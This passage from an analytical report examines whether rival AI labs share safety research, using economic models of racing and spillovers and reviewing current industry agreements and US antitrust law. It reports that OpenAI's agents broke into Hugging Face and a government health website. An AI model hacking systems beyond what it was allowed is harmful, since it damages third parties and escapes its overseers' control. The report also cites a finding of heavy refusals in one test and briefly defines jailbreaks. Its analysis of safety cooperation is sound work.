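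If the result also cuts B's unit cost by a dollar, A earns 13 less each year. If B would have found the same saving within a year anyway, A loses 13 in total and still shares the result. If B would never have found it, A loses 132 and keeps the result to itself. In that case, A refuses to share any result that saves B more than about 60 cents per unit, or 1.5 percent of B's unit cost.

The result lowers the risk only if B uses it, and B may not want to. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects developers to face tradeoffs between safety and aspects of performance such as cost, speed or reasoning ability. It recommends making safe designs cheaper to use, and adds that some design choices might improve both safety and performance. The table shows what each lab gains if B uses the result, assuming the effect on B's costs is permanent.

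| Effect on B's unit cost | A's gain | B's gain | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1.00 | 214 | −182 | A offers the result, B doesn't use it |
| Rises by 0.25 | 113 | 14 | B receives and uses it |
| None | 80 | 80 | B receives and uses it |
| Falls by 0.50 | 14 | 214 | B receives and uses it |
| Falls by 1.00 | −52 | 351 | A keeps it |

Without payments, A shares a result and B uses it only if it raises B's unit cost by less than about 30 cents or lowers it by less than about 60 cents. Payments could widen this range. In the last row, B could pay A for the result, although B would have to judge its value before seeing it. In the first row, A could pay B to adopt the safer method.

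A larger lab is more willing to share safety results. A's yearly loss from a small improvement in B's product grows in proportion to A's sales, but in this model A's profit, which it stands to lose in a disaster, grows with the square of its sales. A lab that sells twice as much can therefore accept about twice as large an improvement in B's product. In the earlier case, by contrast, a leader with lower production costs refused full cooperation once its advantage was large enough. A struggling lab has little to lose in a disaster, so it has little reason to share safety results or pay for them.

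The condition includes only A's own losses. Harm to the public enters S only if A would have to pay for it or cares about it for other reasons, so a lab may withhold a result even when sharing it would be better for society.

### Free riding without exclusion

Now suppose five labs compete in the same market. Each earns 100 a year and has a stake of 1,000. A research project costing 120 would produce a pure safety result, which doesn't affect anyone's product. Each lab that uses the result becomes one percentage point less likely to cause a disaster. If all five use it, each gains 50.

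No group of labs would want to keep a pure safety result from another lab, whatever the spillover. If four labs shut out the fifth, they would sell no more, and each would lose 10 because the fifth lab would be more dangerous. In the cost-cutting model with five firms, by contrast, exclusion was profitable whenever the spillover was below about 0.79.

It doesn't remove the motive to let others pay. The table shows what happens as labs stop contributing but continue to receive the result.

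| Labs that pay | Cost to each | Net gain of a lab that pays | Gain of a lab that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 26 | none in this group |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | −10 | 50 |

If one of the five labs leaves, the other four still gain from the project and carry on. A second lab can leave for the same reason, so three labs pay for research that protects all five. A third lab stays because the last two would lose money without it and stop, and it would then earn nothing instead of 10.

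The members could threaten to withhold the result from a lab that leaves, but this threat is weak. The leaver would still gain 40 from having four safer rivals, more than the 26 it earned as a member, and each remaining member would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. In the cost-cutting example at β = 0.8, firms stayed because they would have lost access to the members' results by leaving. With a pure safety result, most of the benefit comes from other labs using it, so a lab loses little by giving up access.

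A pure safety result is close to what economists call a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers and high upfront costs probably lead to too little exploratory safety research, and proposes compulsory insurance as one remedy. If labs had to insure through a mutual company they owned together, they would in effect have to join a safety research venture. This rule would keep labs from leaving the venture, since they couldn't stop paying and stay in business.

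### Results that also improve the product

Some safety results make the recipient's product more capable or easier to sell. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method makes models safer and improves their performance.

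A dual-use result of this kind again gives labs a reason to exclude a rival. Suppose the five labs' result also cuts the unit cost of any lab that uses it by a dollar. If all five use it, each earns 103.4 a year. If four keep it from the fifth, those four earn 106.8 each. Over time, each of the four gains about 34 from the exclusion and loses 10 from the higher risk that the fifth lab causes a disaster, so they exclude it. They would share the result only if it cut the fifth lab's chance of causing a disaster by more than 3.4 percentage points, or if the cost saving were below about 30 cents.

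The excluded lab would gain about 170 from the result, and the other four together would lose just under 100 by sharing it. The excluded lab could therefore compensate them for letting it in. But another group of four could then do better by shutting out one of the current members, as in the cost-cutting example at a spillover of 0.6.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the risk that shared safety research could advance everyone's capabilities from the risk that it could advance a rival's relative to one's own. A lab's profits suffer mainly from a rival's relative gain. In the two-firm example, if both labs cut their unit costs by a dollar, each earns 13 more a year. An advance in everyone's capabilities still matters to the sharing condition, because more capable systems may be more dangerous, which would make Δp smaller.

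Their paper, which is about rival states such as the United States and China, argues that cooperation is less risky on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. It usually confirms what a developer has said and adds no new abilities, although mathematical proofs about a system can reveal properties its developer didn't know about. Protocols are written best practices, which mostly record what everyone already knows. General software for safety research, however, could also speed up other research.

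These are expert judgements about categories of research, and they include concerns about national secrets that matter less between companies in one country. They also suggest that a lab reveals little by sharing a protocol that records common knowledge, but that doing so may not make the recipient much safer.

### Failures that help a rival

A disaster that destroys every lab's business is an extreme case. If B's product exposes customers' data or gives dangerous advice, its customers may switch to A. In the two-firm example, A would earn 900 instead of 400 in a year when B had to withdraw from the market, so A would give up 500 by helping B prevent such a failure.

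Suppose a result has no effect on B's product and prevents failures of both kinds. If a fraction w of them would have destroyed both labs, and the rest would have taken B out of the market for a year, A gains by sharing when

w × 4,000 > (1 − w) × 500

This holds when w, the share of failures that would have hurt everyone, is above one ninth. Below that, A does better to keep the result to itself.

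A serious safety failure at B can also reduce A's sales. Such failures are rare, so customers may not be able to tell whether A's systems are safer than B's, and may buy less from both. If a failure at B lowered the highest price anyone would pay from 100 to 90 for a year, A would earn 278 instead of 400, so A would want to prevent it.

Labs compete partly on safety where customers can compare it directly. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, note that people are unlikely to buy self-driving cars that don't perform well and drive safely. Customers can also see how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests. This suggests that labs will keep methods for improving such visible features private and will be more willing to share methods for preventing rare disasters.

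### Do recipients use safety results to move faster?

Sharing may achieve less than expected if B responds by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarises the best-known example, Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that seatbelt laws were associated with more aggressive driving, which offset part of the protection.

An AI lab could take the extra risk by developing faster. Suppose B's chance of causing a disaster is 5 percent and rises in proportion to its speed. Going 1 percent faster then raises the chance by 0.05 percentage points, which adds 2 to B's expected loss, given its stake of 4,000. B has no reason to change its speed if going 1 percent faster would also earn it 2.

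If A's result halves the danger at every speed, B's chance of causing a disaster at its current speed falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. Going 1 percent faster now adds only 1 to B's expected loss, instead of 2, so B speeds up. If another 1 percent is always worth 2 to B, it doubles its speed and the risk returns to 5 percent. If the value of another 1 percent has fallen to 1.40 by the time B reaches 1.4 times its old speed, B stops there, with a risk of 3.5 percent. B considers only its own stake, although its extra speed also endangers A.

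In the model that Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) present in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, competition can also completely cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough, even if every company learns of it, because companies can trade the added safety for more performance (Modeling Cooperation, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*). But if companies can't affordably increase performance any further, they can't make this trade, and risk falls. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, because they are already pushing performance as far as they can. According to Modeling Cooperation, a breakthrough could even raise total risk in the model, but this requires restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice.

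Lower risk can also undermine an existing agreement to go slowly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose normal or accelerated development. The winner receives A and the loser B, and if either country accelerates, both pay an expected disaster cost c. The chance that a country wins is one half if both choose the same speed, and x, which is less than one half, if it alone goes at normal speed. A country gains by accelerating alone if

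(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 1,000, B is 200 and x is 0.3, the left side is 160. When c is 200, both countries can keep to normal development, and each expects 600. If a safety result halves c to 100, each country prefers to accelerate regardless of what the other does. Each then expects 500, so the result leaves both worse off even though it makes acceleration safer.

The example assumes that the countries were already going slowly. They might not have been, because both accelerating is also an equilibrium when c is 200. In this model, one accelerating country creates the full danger, so the other has nothing more to lose by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome could change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. In a version played over many rounds, they find that restraint is easier to sustain when the decisive breakthrough is unlikely in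 any one round and slower development brings large benefits in the meantime.

### Three labs in a race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies how a shared hazard affects speed. Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

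Danger rises as systems become more capable and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the remaining value of all three labs. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize. Finishing earlier makes a lab more likely to win, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

Gan works out how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative danger before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab, this hurdle is

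Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, it is only r, or 0.25 percent.

The hurdles differ for two reasons. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, which turns r into 3r. Each lab also hopes to take the prize from the others, which adds 7.5 percentage points. Under a common rule, the labs count all of the danger to themselves and ignore the prize, because one of them will win it anyway.

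| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. Only the other two rows are results. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The common rule maximises the labs' combined value and does not count harm to anyone else.

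Restraint by one lab achieves much less than the common rule. If a single lab adopts the rule's research share, the other two slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

Gan also finds that if each lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule. No lab could get ahead, so moving faster wouldn't help it win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all three, so each would take account of all the danger it created. Sharing results without a joint budget slowed research in the two-firm model for a similar reason, but that hurt customers, whereas the slowdown in Gan's model protects the labs.

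Publishing research would remove the incentive to race only if labs published everything immediately. A delay would give the publishing lab a lead, and private research would restore the incentive. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Gan distinguishes publishing capability findings from publishing safety findings, and doesn't show that publishing safety findings would slow any lab down. A lab that published only its safety findings would withhold the capability findings it would need to share to remove the incentive to race.

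The model gives a rough idea of how labs might respond to better safety knowledge. Gan varies the "safety yield", which is how much each month of safety research adds to a lab's knowledge. If labs shared their safety results, each would learn faster, much as if its yield had risen.

| Safety yield compared with the baseline | Chance of catastrophe if labs kept their old speed | Computing power racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe when they race |
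|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Racing labs lose 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain by moving faster. In the last row they have reached the highest research share the model allows, so a further safety gain couldn't make them move any faster. Doubling the yield lowers the risk more than one lab's restraint does, but much less than a common rule does. If sharing worked like a higher yield, it would be worthwhile but wouldn't replace limits on speed.

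The same adjustment applies to the sharing condition. If B offset 30 percent of the reduction in risk by moving faster, A would gain 56 from sharing instead of 80. The largest permanent saving in B's unit cost that A would accept would fall from about 60 cents to 42, and further if B's extra speed also took sales from A. A would still share a pure safety result.

Gan states four limits:

- Labs can't change their research shares over time, and the main results hold safety effort fixed, treat the labs as alike and ignore revenue from customers.
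- Computing power grows at a set rate whatever the labs do, and the model omits how publication at home would affect access abroad.
- Safety learning doesn't speed up as total computing power grows.
- The numbers describe an illustrative scenario and don't come from evidence about cause and effect.

Some assumptions also matter more than others. For example, if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed 50 percent.

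### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed in response to each other. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can occur at any time and would end both firms' profits.

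The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together along the threshold at speed g. Let u be the rate at which a firm's own progress increases its profit, v the rate at which its rival's progress reduces it, and λ the rate at which disasters occur above the threshold. The simplest version, where λ is constant, has three cases.

| Disaster rate | Can both firms race forever? | Can both pace forever? |
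|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(u − v) | Yes | No |
| Between the two limits | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)u | No | Yes |

The table assumes that firms respond only to their current positions and start level at the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(u − v), so racing is better for both when the disaster rate is below that amount. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)u of growth, so it slows down only when the disaster rate is above (1 − g)u.

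If u is 2, v is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, which falls between them, both firms would do better by pacing, but each would race if it expected the other to. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of this middle case, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced at once.

In the equilibrium where firms pace, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may pause until safety or its rival catches up, or race a little further first. If safety is already too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because pausing would sacrifice too much growth while the danger continued. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to reach before the leader is far past the threshold.

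Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only when the firm deploys them, after a fixed delay, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. When the disaster rate is below the lower limit, no delay is short enough to sustain pacing. Between the two limits, pacing requires a short delay, and above the upper limit it can be sustained with any delay. With the numbers above and a disaster rate of 0.9, the delay must be too short for a firm racing in secret to raise its profit more than about 84 percent above what it would earn by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

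*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, studies firms that can't restart once they stop. If the firms observe each other poorly, both may keep going, because if one stopped, the other would find out too late. When each firm has strong enough doubts about the other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

Gan models how fast labs develop, as do Fudenberg and Koh, but neither model includes a decision to share a safety result. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. The finding about hidden progress still applies to sharing, because a lab that can't see how fast its rival is moving can't tell whether the rival has used a shared result to become safer or to speed up.

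In the model, safety research that raises the level of capability labs can reach safely supports restraint, but research that makes it less dangerous to exceed that level can weaken restraint. If shared research raised the speed of the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example, the upper limit would fall from 1 to 0.8. At a disaster rate of 0.9, the firms could still pace, but racing forever would no longer be an equilibrium. If the research instead halved the disaster rate above the threshold to 0.45, the rate would fall below the lower limit of 0.5, and the firms could no longer sustain permanent pacing.

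## What do AI labs share now, and what does competition law allow?

AI labs already share some of their safety work, mostly test results and warnings about threats, but they withhold much of what would help a rival build a better product. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on common safety standards. Three days later, customers sued four labs over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. US law can allow rivals to share technical results but is much stricter about agreements on how fast to develop a product or when to release it.

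### What labs share

| What labs share | Who receives it | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers and reports on safety tests | Anyone | Each lab chooses what to publish |
| Warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members of the Frontier Model Forum | An agreement announced in 2025 |
| Results of testing each other's models | OpenAI and Anthropic, then the public | One exercise in 2025, on released models |
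| Accounts of accidents | Anyone | Largely the lab's choice |
| Ideas for common standards | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Private talks |

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to warn each other about flaws that attackers could exploit, threats to their systems, and dangerous capabilities in their models. For example, a member might report a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The other members can then protect their own models but gain little else, so the sender loses almost no sales by warning them.

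In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and each learned about weaknesses that its own tests might have missed. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, while its own models refused less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests.

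Labs also publish accounts of accidents. During a safety test in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. A report like this can keep other labs from repeating the mistake.

Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in backing the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their most advanced models, allow some independent testing, and give early warnings. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

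### What labs keep to themselves

Outsiders can't list everything a lab withholds, but the companies with the leading closed models clearly don't release the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), their training data, or most of the methods they used. They also don't usually let competitors test a model before its release.

The 2025 tests covered only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the two labs may have feared that work on unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. They may also have wanted to hide their next products from a competitor. The tests fit both explanations, but legal guidance would address only the fear of regulators.

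Felstead lists six kinds of cooperation that could make AI safer: testing each other's models, reporting accidents, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power, pausing development together, and setting standards. The labs have publicly done some testing and reporting, and have begun to discuss standards. Exchanging unpublished safety methods would give rivals more, and there is little public evidence that labs do it. The sharing condition in the last chapter roughly predicts this, since some of those methods would also improve a rival's product. But outsiders see only what labs disclose, so they can't tell how many useful results labs hold back.

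Labs can also say too little about accidents. OpenAI's agents infiltrated an Australian government health website in 2026, and the government called the disclosure inadequate. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government plans to make frontier AI companies report incidents quickly. It also accepted a review's recommendation to explore protections that would encourage companies to report accidents and near misses. The government's announcement didn't include limits on how others could use these reports. Without such limits, a lab that reports an accident may be giving evidence to regulators, customers' lawyers and competitors.

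### How much reaches rivals anyway?

No one appears to have directly measured the spillover β between AI labs. Three indirect measures suggest that a good deal of knowledge leaks out of labs, but none gives a value for β, and they are even less informative about safety research.

The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is the easiest to measure, because anyone can download an open model's weights. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. That is much shorter than the six months to a year that executives in the 1980s survey most often gave for copying a typical unpatented product.

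A short lag doesn't necessarily mean that β is high. Suppose a rival matches a lab's advance after three months, and the advance stays useful for two years. If the rival would never have found it alone, it receives 21 of the 24 months of benefit, so β is about 0.88. If it would have found the advance by itself after eight months, leaks gave it only five extra months, so β is about 0.21 even though the lag is the same. The lag also depends on each developer's computing power, which has nothing to do with leaks.

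Staff moves are another indirect measure. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems follow their developers' intentions), resigned and joined Anthropic in May 2024. Researchers who change employers bring their experience, including knowledge of what didn't work, but can't lawfully take confidential documents. Counting such moves doesn't show how valuable each researcher's knowledge is or whether the new employer uses it.

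Rivals can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It warned that models copied this way may lack the original's safeguards. If so, imitation spreads capabilities faster than safety, and a measure based on imitation would greatly overestimate β for safety research.

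Researchers could measure β directly by tracking one safety result from the lab that found it to its rivals. If the result cut dangerous failures by 40 percent at the first lab and by 10 percent at a rival that learned of it without paying, β would be 0.25 for that result and that rival. For published work, β would depend mostly on whether rivals could use the method and chose to, while for secret work it could be close to zero. An average across all of a lab's safety research would hide this difference.

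When labs share a hazard, rivals can also benefit from safety research without learning anything from it. In the last chapter's five-lab example, every lab would gain 10 even if only the lab that found the result used it. Each rival would gain as much as the lab that did the work, so the spillover β, defined as a share of benefits, would be 1 even though no knowledge had leaked. Catch-up times, staff moves and imitation can't measure this kind of benefit.

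### The September talks and the planned standards body

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said on 15 September 2026 that his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he compared this to airlines' cooperation on safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the labs were modelling the body on FINRA, the US regulator for brokers and investment firms, which is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for its own industry.

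The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported nine days later that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December 2026, no major news outlet appears to have reported its founding.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told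 the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

According to 李, the body would have four main tasks:

- support testing by outsiders before labs deploy their models;
- write rules for how labs report safety and security accidents;
- settle how labs should carry out safety promises they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

The working group hadn't decided on the body's membership or whether the body should also run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, though some in the group thought it had too few resources to keep up.

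None of these tasks would require a lab to hand its safety research to a competitor. Shared rules for reporting accidents would come closest, because labs would have to reveal what went wrong and perhaps how they fixed it. Outside testing could also help by showing whether a lab was developing AI faster than its rivals believed.

Stan notes that the companies hadn't set out any enforcement powers. FINRA can punish brokers because US law requires most of them to belong to it, and a federal agency oversees it. A voluntary body could expel a lab that broke the rules, but the lab could go on selling its products, so expulsion would matter only to the extent that customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

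### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
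2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is the only part of the accord they carry out together. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord isn't a law and sets no common auditor or testing method. Two labs could therefore pass their audits after very different tests. Each company's auditors report to its own board committee, so rivals wouldn't necessarily learn what an audit found.

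The accord became more specific in December. The companies met administration officials on the 3rd and agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. These are public promises, and missing one of the dates would not break any law.

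The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into laws or regulations. For now, the accord covers more of the leading US companies than the planned standards body does, but it calls for less joint work. It doesn't require any company to share safety results or slow down.

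### What US law says about joint research

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A lab that shares safety research would usually want a court to apply the rule of reason.

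The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), the current form of the law under which the ventures in Duso and colleagues' study registered, guarantees this for qualifying research ventures. Felstead explains that a well-designed safety collaboration could qualify, because the act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The act also limits damages to the actual harm, rather than the triple damages antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim, and can let the winning side recover its legal fees.

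The limit on damages could change a lab's decision. In the last chapter's example, sharing a pure safety result was worth 80 to lab A. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a court will find the sharing illegal and value customers' losses at 600. With triple damages, the expected cost is 90, so A keeps the result to itself. If A would owe only actual damages, the expected cost falls to 30 and A shares. These numbers are invented, but they show how even a small chance of losing in court could stop a useful exchange.

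The act doesn't protect agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, unless the restriction protects confidential information they contributed. Labs could therefore set a joint budget for shared safety research and still be covered, but a promise to do less capability research of their own probably wouldn't be covered. SEMATECH's members avoided this problem because each could do any other research it liked.

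Until December 2024, companies could also consult the government's guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which described "safety zones" for collaborations that the government would rarely challenge. A research collaboration generally qualified only if at least three independent efforts outside it could do comparable work. A venture of two or three AI labs might have qualified, but one that included every leading lab wouldn't have, because no comparable efforts would have remained outside it.

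The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, withdrew the guidelines as out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the commission and now its chair, voted against withdrawal. As of early December 2026, the agencies don't appear to have published a replacement. But the lack of guidelines didn't stop the forum's information-sharing agreement or the tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, which both came after the withdrawal.

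A company can instead ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which the department states how it would apply the law to a particular proposal. Felstead considers this more onerous than general guidelines. A company must also describe its plan to the government before getting an answer, which may not suit labs whose ideas are still changing.

### Sharing results and agreeing on pace

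Most legal opinion on AI safety cooperation depends on whether each lab still decides its own prices, products and release dates. A lab that learns about a jailbreak from a rival still makes all of these decisions itself, but one that agrees to delay its next model gives up control over its release date.

| What labs do | How US law is likely to treat it |
|---|---|
| One lab slows down by its own choice | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
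| Labs exchange jailbreaks, threat reports or defences | Unlikely to cause concern if they leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Labs test each other's models or do safety research together | A court weighs the benefits against the harm |
| Labs discuss release dates or spending on training | Risky, because rivals could use the information to compete less |
| Labs agree to pause or to delay releases | May count as restricting output, which the NCRPA doesn't protect |

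The second row follows the two agencies' 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, the statement covers technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts such exchanges from antitrust law. Felstead thinks some AI safety research might already fit this exemption, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly.

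AI labs can agree on how to test whether a model helps people make weapons and still each decide when to release their own models. If they also agree not to release a model until it passes, they have set a condition for selling it. This condition may be justified, but a court would probably examine it more closely than an agreement on the test alone.

OpenAI's charter contains a similar problem. It promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI could stop competing without making an agreement, but Felstead points out that it could hardly help the other project without that project's consent, and this consent could turn the promise into an agreement to reduce output. The charter is vague about when the promise would apply, so nobody may ever have to resolve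 this question.

The lawsuit of September 2026 tests the last row of the table. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers sued on behalf of customers across the United States. They say the labs largely coordinated on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The plaintiffs accept that a lab may slow down by itself, but object to labs agreeing to do so, which they argue makes subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees at several labs acknowledged strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

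The plaintiffs may struggle to show that an agreement exists, because the labs' public agreement with an essay doesn't prove that they made a binding deal. The economic harm the plaintiffs describe is plausible. In the two-firm model, joint budgeting reduces research and raises prices when the spillover, β, is below one half, but helps customers when it is above one half. Nobody has measured β between AI labs, so no one knows which case is closer to theirs.

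An agreed slowdown could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which the two-firm model leaves out. In Gan's model, a common rule made a catastrophe much less likely, so customers might get worse products and still be better off. US courts may not be allowed to weigh that safety benefit against the harm to customers. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. In that case, engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The court did not accept the danger of competition itself as a defence.

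### Do the labs need an exemption?

Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between labs, or at least to allow them through a narrow waiver for certain conversations. According to Business Today, Lehane confirmed that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver but said the three companies could work on safety without one. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports that Altman took the same position. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disagree about whether the law is an obstacle to working together on safety.

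They may have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than permission to talk about safety. A waiver for conversations wouldn't necessarily protect an agreement that came out of them.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal reported in September that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source, but that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year. As described, the bill covers information sharing and wouldn't protect a joint pause.

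The main argument for an exemption is that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation, including cooperation that courts would eventually allow. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards. He suggests that Congress amend the NCRPA to allow output restrictions demonstrably linked to reducing risk. A restriction would have to be temporary, transparent and open to review, and labs could use it only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability.

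Current and former officials mostly think that existing law is enough. Mondaq collects their statements from September 2026:

- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that any leading lab with a concern could get a meeting.
- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products and contain no exception for AI.
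- Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.
- Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large firms would use the two together to keep out competitors.

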